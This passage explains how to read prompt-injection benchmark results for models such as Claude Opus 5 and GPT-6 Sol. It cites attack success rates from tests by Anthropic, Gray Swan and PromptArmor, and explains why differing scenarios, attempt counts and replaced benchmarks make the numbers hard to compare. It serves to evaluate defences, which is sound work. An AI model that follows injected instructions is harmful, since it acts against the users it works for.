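Claude Opus 5 scored 0% in Anthropic's test of web browsing in its own software, 2.0% in Gray Swan's test, which gave the attacker 15 attempts at a general set of scenarios, and 10.0% in PromptArmor's test, which used long office jobs. These results don't contradict one another, because the tests measured different things.

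GPT-6 Sol's 2.9% and Opus 5's 2.0% also don't show that Anthropic's model is safer, because the figures come from different scenarios and different attackers. The 2.0% covers up to 15 attempts, so a single-attempt rate would need to be far lower than 2.0% to represent the same level of protection.

One developer's results can also be hard to compare over time. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it used a new benchmark to measure part of the model's improvement in resisting injection. Developers have good reason to replace tests whose attacks no longer fool any model, because those tests can't measure further progress. But they can only compare a new model with an older one if they run both on the same test.
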